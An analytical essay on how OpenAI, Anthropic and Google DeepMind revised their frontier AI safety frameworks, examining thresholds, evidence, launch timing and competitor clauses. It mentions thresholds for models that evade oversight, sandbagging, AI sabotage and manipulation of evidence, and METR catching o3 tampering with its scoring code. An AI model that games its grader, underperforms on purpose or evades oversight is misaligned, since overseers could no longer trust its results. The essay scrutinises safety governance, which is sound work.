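OpenAI didn't say which criterion persuasion failed. thezvi concluded that it must be the last one and saw some merit in that reasoning, since people have less need to prepare for a harm they can fix after it starts. But people who have been persuaded of something may not want to fix the harm. A very persuasive model might also convince its users that it wasn't very persuasive, and they would then be poor judges of whether anything had gone wrong.

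Other critics worried about the timing and the people affected. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the decision a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, pointed to the danger for children and people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing them.

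There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision. An unnamed AI safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a biological weapon. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. Anthropic also left persuasion out of its 2024 policy, saying in a footnote that it didn't yet understand the risk well enough to include it.

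OpenAI referred in general terms to its own testing, outside experts and "lessons from the field", but cited no result showing that tests of persuasion had failed or that the danger was smaller than it had thought. The same revision created "research categories" for risks that didn't yet meet the criteria, including sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) and nuclear and radiological threats. Putting persuasion there would have been a narrower change, keeping it in the framework while researchers worked on better tests.

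Google DeepMind gave more specific grounds for its new threshold, which covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, leading to harm on a severe scale. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the threshold built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. A company representative said in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* that the company had developed new tests, including studies with human participants. These tests weaken the argument that persuasion is too hard to test, though their existence doesn't show how well they predict harm outside the laboratory.

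Even so, the company's announcement reported no result that made the threshold necessary. Adding the threshold also required little of the company if no model was close to reaching it, and the wording leaves much to judgement about what counts as a substantial change of belief. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still labels the threshold "exploratory" and describes research on the risk as nascent.

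The two companies' reasoning is more similar than their decisions. Google DeepMind also thinks that society can defend itself against manipulation, and that the harm would develop relatively slowly. It uses these points to argue against very costly security for a manipulative model, whereas OpenAI used society's role to help justify leaving the risk out of its framework. Better measurements of persuasion might not have resolved this disagreement, because it is partly about what a scaling policy is for.

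### A tighter policy with little evidence

Google DeepMind's version 3.1, published in April 2026, mostly made the policy stricter. It added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the existing Critical Capability Levels and cover significant but not severe harm. One is for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other is for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that they will seriously undermine human control.

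When a model reaches one of these levels, Google DeepMind must assess the risk that remains after safeguards. At a Critical level, it must also write a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company already had "alert thresholds", but those mark when a model may soon reach a Critical level. The tracked levels cover lesser dangers that the company considers worth managing in their own right.

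Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for models that reach a Critical level for misuse. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a blog review by GovAI researchers, earlier versions recommended the second security level defined by the research organisation RAND. The new "Security Level 2+" adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It may include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams, and staff who hunt for intruders around the clock.

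The changes on misalignment are harder to judge. Flynn and colleagues describe an earlier version that gave deceptive reasoning its own Critical levels, on an exploratory basis. Version 3.1 puts stealth and awareness in the lower, tracked tier, but sets out a more definite process for the company to follow when a model reaches that tier.

These revisions come with very little evidence. The changelog lists the changes but not the reasons for them. In a short note added to the 2025 announcement, Flynn and colleagues say the tracked levels should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. They give this as the purpose of the levels and cite no finding behind it. The policy gives reasons for its security levels, but mostly for not setting them higher. None of these reasons includes an attack, test result or near miss that showed the old level was too low.

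Google DeepMind may well have such evidence. It says it will review the framework at least once a year, drawing on test results, outside research and its own record of following the rules. But the resulting assessment goes to internal bodies, and the company doesn't promise in the framework to publish it. The GovAI researcher welcomed the revision overall but asked for a better justification of the chosen levels, and noted that the policy doesn't explain how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm in practice.

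Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework was mostly a tightening, but it does worse than Anthropic's 2024 revision on the test of evidence alone. An unnecessary safeguard usually does less damage than a missing one, but a stricter rule is easier to remove if the company recorded no reason for adopting it. If Google DeepMind went back to the old security level next year, an outsider would have no published finding to cite against the decision.

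### Choosing among true observations

A company can cite accurate evidence for every revision and still mislead, because it chooses which observations to act on. Suppose staff find ten faults in a policy over a year, five showing that it is too strict and five that it is too lax. If the company publishes and fixes only the faults that make the policy too strict, every reason it gives will be true and every change will fix a real problem, but the policy will only have become looser.

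One way to look for this is to ask what other conclusions an observation would support. Three of Anthropic's four shortfalls could have led to stricter rules or more resources. The late tests could have justified a bigger testing team, the missing elicitation methods could have justified a longer list of required methods, and the unknown safety margin could have justified more frequent tests. Anthropic's lesson about flexibility was the most convenient of several reasonable conclusions.

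Known facts that the company left out can also be informative. Goldman and Kahn note that studies had already found chatbots to be highly persuasive when OpenAI dropped its persuasion category. OpenAI's announcement doesn't discuss those studies. A company trying to learn whether persuasion belonged in its policy would have had good reason to address them, though they don't prove that the decision was wrong, since a persuasive chatbot isn't necessarily dangerous.

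Selective use of evidence is harder to detect when the lesson is broad. Only a few facts could justify moving a test deadline by a week, but a company could cite many to support a change as general as Anthropic's 2026 move away from "hard commitments", the term used in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of that revision.

A company could limit its discretion over revisions by saying in advance which findings would lead to which changes. Anthropic's first policy did a little of this. Anthropic promised that if a model passed the next danger level during training, it would investigate and promptly update the policy to prevent a repeat, for example by testing more often or more thoroughly. If a test proved too cautious, the company would design a new one and amend the policy before training continued. Anthropic made both promises before it knew which kind of mistake it would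 make, so it couldn't have chosen them to suit the result.

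## Whether the thresholds can still be checked

A threshold limits a company's discretion only if other people can tell when a model has reached it. A revision makes the threshold harder to check if an outsider with all the data on a model could tell whether the model crosses it under the old wording but not under the new.

Making a threshold harder to cross doesn't necessarily make it harder to check. If a company raised a threshold from a tenfold saving to a hundredfold one, models would take longer to reach it, but outsiders could check it just as easily. Several revisions in 2025 and 2026 changed both how hard thresholds are to cross and how hard they are to check, and not always in the same direction.

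### A baseline without dates

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerns models that speed up AI research. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) applied the threshold to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Seven months later, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) changed this to a model that "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

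Suppose an outsider has a reliable index showing that AI progress is three times as fast as its 2020–2024 average, mainly because of one model. Under the old wording, the model has crossed the threshold. Under the new wording, whether it has crossed depends on which past years are used for comparison. If progress speeds up by 40% a year, it will be about 2.7 times as fast after three years (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4), but always only 1.4 times as fast as the year before. A company that always compared progress with the previous year might never call the acceleration substantial. Google DeepMind hasn't said it would do this, but the new wording allows it.

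The old wording wasn't exact either. It gave the doubling only as an example ("e.g."), and neither version specifies how to measure AI progress. An outsider who found a 1.8-fold acceleration could have argued either way about whether it met the threshold, but it would have been hard to deny that a fourfold acceleration did.

Dropping "can" made the threshold easier to check in one respect, because it's easier to tell whether something has happened than whether it could happen. But the old threshold applied to a model that could cause the acceleration, even if nobody had used it that way yet. The new one applies only once the acceleration has happened, which is late for a rule meant to get safeguards ready in time. Google still has alert thresholds to give earlier warning, but for AI research it may base them on information about its own progress, which outsiders don't have.

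A second research threshold changed in the same revision. It used to cover a model that could automate the whole process of AI research at a competitive cost. It now covers one that could do the work of "any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. If "any team" means a single team, the new threshold is much easier to cross than the old one. If it means every team, the new threshold may be about as hard to cross. Either way, only Google knows what its teams do and what they cost.

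### From the cost of an attack to expected harm

Version 2.0 also had two thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reached one if it could drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations, for example by automating them. It reached the other if it significantly helped with high-impact attacks and cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. Version 3.0 merged these into one threshold, which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

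Suppose exercises show that high-impact attacks cost an average of $500,000 without the model and $40,000 with it. The model cuts the cost by a factor of more than twelve, so it crosses the old threshold. To apply the new one, an outsider would also have to estimate how many groups would attempt such attacks, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Two careful analysts could agree on the results of every exercise and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the new threshold.

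The new wording is tied more closely to harm, though. A threefold saving on a common attack might do more harm than a tenfold saving on one that hardly anyone wants to carry out, so the merged threshold could catch some models that the old ones would have missed. But it is weaker for attacks on poorly defended organisations, because a model that automated them now crosses it only if the attacks count as high-impact and the added harm is severe.

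Google DeepMind made a similar change to its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The old version concerned a substantial increase in a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one concerns additional expected harm in certain "reference scenarios", which the framework doesn't describe. This makes the threshold harder to check, though it is broader in one respect because it also covers attackers with medium resources.

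### Anthropic gives up a test score

Anthropic (2023) set one of its first thresholds, for self-replication, at success on 50% of a list of tasks. Version 2.0 dropped the 50% score in October 2024 and added a threshold for AI research, which a model reached if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or cause "dramatic acceleration" in the scaling of AI.

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, criticised the revision for replacing precise definitions with vague descriptions, citing the change from the 50% score to the new research threshold. It argued that without fixed benchmarks, outsiders would have to trust Anthropic to handle matters properly, and the company could change its standards as its models improved. SaferAI had expected the policy to become more specific as Anthropic gained experience.

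The example is flawed because the two thresholds concern different dangers and the 50% score was based on the placeholder tasks that Anthropic had already replaced. The other ASL-3 threshold in the first policy, for help with catastrophic misuse, never had a number. SaferAI also noted that the new research threshold included a figure, a roughly thousandfold increase in a year.

SaferAI was still right that outsiders lost a way to check the thresholds. Outsiders with access to a model can repeat a published test and see whether the model scores 50%. They can also criticise the written arguments that replaced such tests, but they have no agreed result to compare those arguments with. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that practically nothing was now predefined, and that the evidence went to a chief executive with strong incentives to deploy the model.

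Anthropic's defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) is that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious for the real danger. This concern is reasonable, since a model might fail a task because of an awkward software tool, or pass because it saw the answer in training. But a company can replace a faulty test with a better one, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench.

### One threshold in four versions

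Anthropic's later revisions of its AI research threshold show how hard the threshold is to define well. Version 2.1 split it in two. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, covered the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. The upper one, AI R&D-5, covered dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic defined as two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 rate happening in one year.

Anthropic measured progress by the effective training compute of the world's most capable model. It estimated that the computing power used in training had grown 4.2-fold a year, and that more efficient algorithms and improvements after training contributed further factors of 2.8 and 3. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35-fold a year, or 1,225-fold over two years, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

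An outsider could check much of this calculation. Anthropic cited published research for the first two factors but called the third an informal estimate. The calculation squares that third factor, so the threshold would be about 550-fold if its true value were 2 and about 2,200-fold if it were 4. The definition was less precise than it looked, but outsiders could see where the uncertainty came from and use their own figures.

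Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both thresholds with one working definition, a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The new definition kept the dates but dropped the unit and the calculation. Version 2.1 also included an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Version 3.0 has no such checkpoint for AI research, although Anthropic wrote that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible.

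Anthropic rewrote the definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and again in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | What crosses the threshold | Baseline for progress | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (upper threshold) | Two years' growth in effective compute in one year, about 1,000-fold | The 2018–2024 average, about 35-fold a year | Estimates of compute, algorithmic efficiency and gains after training |
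| 3.0 | A model that could compress two years of progress into one | 2018–2024, with no figure | An agreed measure of progress |
| 3.1 | Models that could replace all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubled rate of progress plausibly due largely to AI | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | Anthropic's internal data, or an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI |
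| 3.4 | As in 3.1, but the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration, where 3.1 required only that it could | The same expected rate, and also the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly | As in 3.1, plus a record of progress over at least three generations of models |

### Why twice the progress means 81-fold

Versions 3.1 and 3.4 include an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. In a baseline year, developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which gives a ninefold effective scale-up (3 × 3). Each year's growth multiplies what came before, so two years' progress in one year means about an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9).

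Anthropic's earlier 1,000-fold figure and its newer 81-fold figure both represent two years of progress in one, so the change doesn't mean that Anthropic lowered its threshold. The figures differ because version 2.1 used estimates of real growth and counted improvements made after training, whereas the newer example uses round numbers and leaves those improvements out. The policy no longer gives an actual estimate of the baseline, so an outsider must find one elsewhere.

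The wording in version 3.0 could also have meant that AI doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic explained that it ruled out this interpretation in version 3.1 because readers had noticed the ambiguity. Doubling productivity is a weaker condition, as the company's own example shows. If researchers get twice as much done and their algorithms therefore improve at twice the usual speed, the algorithms become nine times as efficient in a year instead of three times. But more productive researchers don't automatically bring more chips, so computing power still grows threefold and the total gain is 27-fold (9 × 3), a third of the 81-fold gain.

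Even 27-fold is optimistic. Experiments need computing power, and some can't start until others have finished, so doubling researchers' output may make algorithmic progress much less than twice as fast. If progress were only 1.4 times as fast, the total scale-up would be about 14-fold. To reach 81-fold with computing power still growing threefold, researchers would have to make three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year.

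For anyone who had read version 3.0 as referring to productivity, the clarification made the threshold much harder to cross. Anthropic said it didn't significantly change the policy's substance. The definition in version 2.1 supports that claim, because it was also about overall progress.

Version 3.4 made a bigger change by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as in the past. Suppose AI progress has long brought a ninefold scale-up each year and still does, but a chip shortage would have cut this to threefold without AI's help. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what would have happened otherwise, since two years at threefold make ninefold. This could cross the threshold under version 3.1 but not under version 3.4, which would require an 81-fold scale-up each year.

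Anthropic explained that it wanted to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a constant rate of progress might stay constant. This makes sense if the main danger is runaway acceleration. But Anthropic also warns in the same policy that AI systems at this level might do much of the research behind risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. Both could happen at a steady rate of progress. A model that did most but not all of Anthropic's research might not cross the threshold by either route.

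Outsiders could also sometimes use the second baseline to show that a model had not crossed the threshold, because they can estimate from public information how fast AI progressed in the past. But to show that it had crossed by this route, they would still need to know how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

### Novel chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's weapons thresholds also changed in 2026, when version 3.0 narrowed them from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to chemical and biological ones. Under that version, a model crosses the higher of the two thresholds if it can significantly help capable groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and use novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

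Anthropic revised this threshold in version 3.3, in May, to "better track the threat model of concern", according to its changelog. As worded in version 3.4, the threshold requires a model to be able to stand in for the rare specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to developing such weapons, which is a higher bar than significant help. But the potential harm now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, a lower bar than before.

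The threshold therefore became harder to cross in one way and easier in another. A model that gave significant help with the most destructive weapons, but couldn't replace a leading specialist, would cross only the old threshold. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for weapons that could do about as much harm as COVID-19, would cross only the new one. Models will probably be able to help specialists before they can replace them, so the new threshold is likely to apply later for the most destructive weapons.

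The new wording is somewhat easier to check in principle. It specifies whose expertise the model must replace, and compares the result with what a team could do using the best models of 2023. But few outsiders could safely run the necessary tests, and publishing detailed results could be dangerous. Checking this threshold would therefore require giving trusted reviewers confidential access.

### Immature measurement as a defence

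The science behind these thresholds is immature, so a precise number might have given false confidence. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached AI R&D-4, the lower research threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company rewrote its research threshold three times between that February and July, and conceded that the threshold had been difficult to put into practice. Google also acknowledges that its risk assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

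But this defence justifies some edits better than others. It supports dropping a test score that predicted danger poorly. It might also support dropping Google DeepMind's doubling, because researchers have no agreed measure of AI progress. It doesn't explain why the company removed the years 2020–2024, since naming a period requires no measurement. Google DeepMind may have had a good reason, such as those years being a poor baseline, but version 3.0 of its framework doesn't include one.

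Critics object to vague thresholds because nobody can show when a company has missed one. If a threshold is a number, critics can argue for a lower one, and a company whose model passes it has to act or openly break its promise. If it depends on a word like "substantially", the company can always reply that the change wasn't substantial enough. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi makes this objection to version 3.0, saying that Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem, writing that developers might disagree about what makes a good risk assessment and that third parties should probably judge such arguments in the end.

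A company can still act honestly under a vague rule, and Anthropic did declare in November 2026 that its AI research threshold had been met. But until a company makes such an announcement, outsiders have little way of telling whether it is sincere when it says a threshold has not been met.

Companies could allow for poor measurement and still keep numerical thresholds. Google DeepMind, for example, could have kept the tenfold cost saving as a provisional trigger. A model that reached it would count as over the threshold unless the company published evidence that the figure was misleading. Outsiders would then have a number to check.

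A company could also treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. Under version 2.1, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Under version 3.4, the research threshold applies only once Anthropic determines that one of its two conditions holds, so inconclusive evidence no longer triggers it automatically. Anthropic could have written it like the more cautious threshold it kept for sabotage by AI systems, which applies as soon as serious sabotage is plausible.

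## Rules changed shortly before they would apply

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had placed under that standard. OpenAI replaced its framework on 15 April 2025 and released its o3 model the next day.

If the old rule would not have restricted the product, a short gap between the revision and the launch is not evidence that the company changed the rule for convenience. Even if the rule would have restricted it, the gap is weaker evidence when revisions would often fall just before a launch anyway.

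### The insider footnote

Anthropic's standard for protecting model weights from theft lists the attackers the company must guard against, including criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees. A footnote limits what Anthropic must do about employees. In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it promised to mitigate only "basic insider risk" and excluded all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders.

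"Sophisticated" here has nothing to do with skill. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A basic insider has neither persistent nor temporary access. (An employee who could request access but hasn't done so fits both definitions.)

| Employee | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
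| No access to systems that process weights, and no way to request it | Covered | Covered |
| Has access or can request it, and isn't working for a state | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Working for a state, but not "highly sophisticated" | Not excluded by the footnote | Excluded |
| Working for a state and "highly sophisticated" | Excluded | Excluded |

The change for state-compromised insiders was smaller than it looks, because the main text of both versions excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, including through its staff. The change was bigger for an employee with access who decides to steal the weights for money, or whose account a criminal gang takes over.

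The AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) criticised the edit in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* the day after the launch. Anthropic hadn't explained what counts as a system that processes weights, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the exclusion covered a few employees or much of the technical staff. Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic could protect itself well against organised criminals, who were still on its list, without guarding against misuse of insiders' access, because criminals often break in by hacking an employee.

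Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. Its main concern about weapons was that large numbers of people might get access to a model without working safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that reliably defeats its safeguards) than through theft, so it considered the few employees able to steal the weights to make little difference to the risk. For its lower AI research threshold, Anthropic was worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

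Greenblatt replied that someone might steal a valuable model for other reasons and that it could then spread widely. A model able to replace a junior researcher could also speed up AI research at a less careful organisation. On weapons alone, though, he had some sympathy for Anthropic's view, and he didn't think a temporary dip in security for Opus 4 was a very big deal.

Whoever is right about that, Anthropic's explanation doesn't account for the timing of the change. Anthropic argued about how harm might happen and cited no discovery made in May. It could have made much the same argument on 31 March, when it revised the policy but left the footnote unchanged.

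### Whether the old footnote applied to Opus 4

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes applying the stricter ASL-3 standard to Opus 4 as a precaution. The company had not determined that the model needed ASL-3, but could not rule it out. Under Anthropic's policy, however, the standard became compulsory once the company concluded that it could not rule out the need.

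The date of that conclusion matters more than the launch date, because someone can steal a model's weights before its release. If Anthropic reached the conclusion before 14 May, the old footnote applied for at least a short time, and the company had to meet it or find an equally secure substitute. Otherwise, Anthropic decided in the last eight days before the launch, under a rule it had just relaxed. Greenblatt didn't know which had happened, but suspected that Anthropic might have been out of compliance before the edit.

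He also described ways Anthropic could have complied. For example, it might have had temporary measures that met the old standard but were too expensive to keep. Under the policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network.

Anthropic's security also went further than the new footnote required. To access the weights, an employee had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then expired. These controls covered the insiders the footnote excludes. Anthropic also promised more work on sophisticated insider threats in its launch announcement. Both facts make it hard to argue that the company simply wanted to stop guarding against these people. But a company can have useful controls and still be unable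 to show that they are good enough, and such a company would benefit greatly from the edit.

A second change affected the same launch. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped this promise in version 2.1 of its policy, 52 days before releasing Opus 4, on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't naturally fall into numbered levels. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Journalist Garrison Lovely reported the dropped promise on launch day in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

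After Lovely's report, Anthropic pointed out that its policy included capability thresholds beyond ASL-3. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered tests to warn that a model was approaching ASL-4, and that the current policy didn't set these out. If Lovely is right, the old promise would have required more work before Opus 4, so even a change made seven weeks before the release can come shortly before a rule would have applied.

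### OpenAI's week in April

A few days before OpenAI's revision, on 11 April, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months with GPT-4 but now sometimes got less than a week with a new model.

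On Monday 14 April, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that normally comes with its models. On Tuesday it published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The same day, TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quoted a spokesperson who said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and wouldn't get its own card. On Wednesday OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, with a system card.

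OpenAI released GPT-4.1 a day before announcing its new approach to testing, although CyberScoop described it as the first model released after the announcement. The launch therefore can't have been authorised under Version 2, but that version's wording is consistent with the company's explanation. In Version 2, OpenAI promises to cover "every frontier model" it plans to release and leaves unclear cases to its own Safety Advisory Group. A missing card can still matter for a model that isn't classed as frontier. SplxAI, a security company, tested GPT-4.1 and found it three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse.

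o3 is a better test, because version 2 did apply to it. The old framework allowed OpenAI to deploy only models rated Medium or below after safeguards, as the company explained when it released o3-mini. OpenAI (2025) reported in the o3 system card that o3 was below High in all three of version 2's categories, so the old rules would probably have allowed its deployment too, though the definitions had changed.

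The old framework also had a category for model autonomy, and o3-mini was the first model to reach Medium in it. Version 2 kept self-improvement as a tracked category but moved the rest of autonomy to the research categories, which have no High or Critical thresholds. METR then found that o3 could complete tasks lasting about an hour and a half with 50% reliability. This was better than other public models had done and exceeded METR's projections. METR also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts, for example by tampering with the code that scored its work.

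METR didn't think these results showed a significant catastrophic risk, and o3 might well have stayed at Medium under the old category, so the evidence doesn't show that OpenAI changed the framework to get o3 released. But under the revised framework, o3 needed no overall autonomy rating, at a time when models were getting noticeably better at working alone.

Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness at OpenAI, responded to the reports about shorter testing. The Decoder quotes him as saying that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Version 2 also relies on automation. Every covered model goes through automated tests, and the Safety Advisory Group can ask for slower studies by experts. OpenAI said it needed this approach because it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

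Four days is very little time to write a framework of this length, so the press reports probably didn't prompt it. If those reports were right, OpenAI had already sped up its testing and then wrote rules to match. That could still be learning if the company had first checked that the automated tests caught the same problems as the slower ones.

### How often chance would produce such a gap

If a company picked a revision date at random, the chance of it falling one to eight days before a launch would depend on how often the company launches models. The estimates below use only launches before each revision, which excludes the launches that raised the suspicion. For OpenAI, the estimate uses the six releases it named when announcing version 2, with separate dates for the preview and full versions of o1.

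| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Period from first policy to the day before the revision | 18 December 2023 to 14 April 2025 (484 days) | 19 September 2023 to 13 May 2025 (603 days) |
| Launches in 2023 and 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May 2024), o1-preview (12 September), o1 (5 December) | Claude 2.1 (21 November 2023), Claude 3 (4 March 2024), Claude 3 Haiku (13 March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June), upgraded 3.5 Sonnet (22 October), 3.5 Haiku (4 November) |
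| Launches in 2025 | Operator (23 January), o3-mini (31 January), deep research (2 February), GPT-4.5 (27 February) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February) |
| Days that fall one to eight days before a launch | 50 | 56 |
| Chance for a random day | 10.3% | 9.3% |

The eight-day periods before seven launches would total 56 days, but two of OpenAI's overlap by six days, leaving it with 50. For each company, the chance that a random day falls in one of these periods is about one in ten. OpenAI's gap was one day, and only seven of the 484 days came immediately before a launch, so the chance of a gap that short was about 1.4%. But OpenAI was launching more often by 2025. Between 1 January and 14 April that year, 26 of 104 days, or one in four, fell within eight days before a launch.

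The eight-day limit was also chosen after seeing Anthropic's gap. Critics would probably have complained about a gap of two or three weeks too. With a 30-day limit, Anthropic's chance rises to about 29%.

The more revisions someone examines, the less surprising it is to find one made shortly before a launch. The three companies' fifteen versions include twelve revisions. If each independently had a 10% chance of falling within eight days before a launch, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. A critic who searched all twelve and reported only the worst case would usually find an example, even if the companies chose their dates at random.

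But chance is a poor explanation for the early revisions taken together. By the end of May 2025, Anthropic had revised its policy three times and OpenAI once. Three of those four revisions came eight days or less before a launch, including Anthropic's version 2.0, published a week before its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If each revision had a 10% chance of landing that close to a launch, the chance of three or more out of four doing so would be about 0.4%.

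So the dates probably weren't random, but the companies weren't necessarily removing rules that would have held up a launch. A company about to judge a new model has an ordinary reason to settle its rules first. Comparing revisions that loosen rules with revisions that tighten them would help separate the two explanations. If both kinds tend to come just before launches, scheduling is the likelier explanation, but if only the loosening ones do, it is likelier that the companies changed the rules to make launching easier. Twelve revisions are too few for a good comparison, especially as many of them loosened some rules and tightened others.

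### Faults that appear on first use

Anthropic's edit may have a more specific innocent explanation. Before the company could rely on ASL-3 protections, it had to write a report arguing that it met each part of the standard. To show that it had mitigated "most insider risk", it first had to decide which insiders count. Staff might have overlooked this for months and noticed only when they had to write the report, shortly before the launch.

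OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its framework that it was close to having models that could pose severe risks, and that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical threshold.

Anthropic needed a clearer footnote because it was applying the standard for the first time, but that doesn't explain why it drew the line where it did. For example, it could have excluded only employees with persistent access and kept the standard for those who had to request access.

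Prior notice would help to separate the two explanations. Anthropic had decided to prepare ASL-3 protections after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, so it had some time to warn people that the insider clause was causing trouble. Its policy required it to publish changes before they took effect but set no minimum period, and Anthropic dated both the announcement and the start of version 2.2 to 14 May. OpenAI had a good opportunity to give notice on 7 February, but its update for the Paris summit still presented the old framework's limits as its current rules. Notice wouldn't prove that a company had learned something, but it would have let critics examine the company's reasons before the product depended on them.

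Dated internal records would be stronger evidence. Outside auditors had examined an early design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements. If the auditors in their reports, or staff in notes from the same period, questioned the value of guarding against insiders with access, that would suggest Anthropic changed the rule because of something it had learned. If the records showed that Anthropic first found it couldn't meet the clause and only then developed its argument about jailbreaks, that would suggest it loosened the rule because it couldn't comply. Anthropic has good security reasons not to publish such documents, but an outside reviewer could read them and report only the dates and the order of events.

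A delay would have been the most convincing sign that the change reflected learning. Anthropic could have held Opus 4 back until it met the old standard, or launched it with interim measures that met that standard and changed the footnote later. Either would have caused some difficulty, and a company that accepts difficulty to keep a rule is more believable when it says the rule is faulty. The lack of a delay is much weaker evidence of a loosened commitment, because a company that sincerely thought the clause was useless would also see little reason to wait.

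## Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

When OpenAI rewrote its policy in April 2025, it reserved the right to weaken its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind made similar allowances that September, and Anthropic already had one in a footnote. These provisions are competitor clauses, which let a company's safeguards depend on what other developers do.

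The usual justification for a competitor clause is marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to what already exists. If people can get help with a biological weapon from a rival's unprotected model, a company that blocks the same requests may prevent very little harm. This justification does not apply if the company has no rivals. A competitor clause can therefore pass the test of independence only if the company has evidence of how its rivals behave and limits what it may do in response.

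### What the companies allow themselves

Anthropic's clause is the oldest, and it later became broader. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2 allowed them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

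| Policy | What a rival must have done | How far safeguards may fall | What the company must make public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 | Passed a threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards, so as to pose a serious risk to the world | No floor, but Anthropic's added risk would have to be small | The overall risk from AI, including its own; it must also press the US government to regulate |
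| OpenAI, April 2025 | Developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Must stay above the rival's level and not meaningfully increase overall risk | The adjustment, with information showing that OpenAI is still more protective |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Made a similarly capable model available with weaker protection | Security may match that of similar models; for deployment, the added risk must be acceptable | Nothing specific to the allowance |

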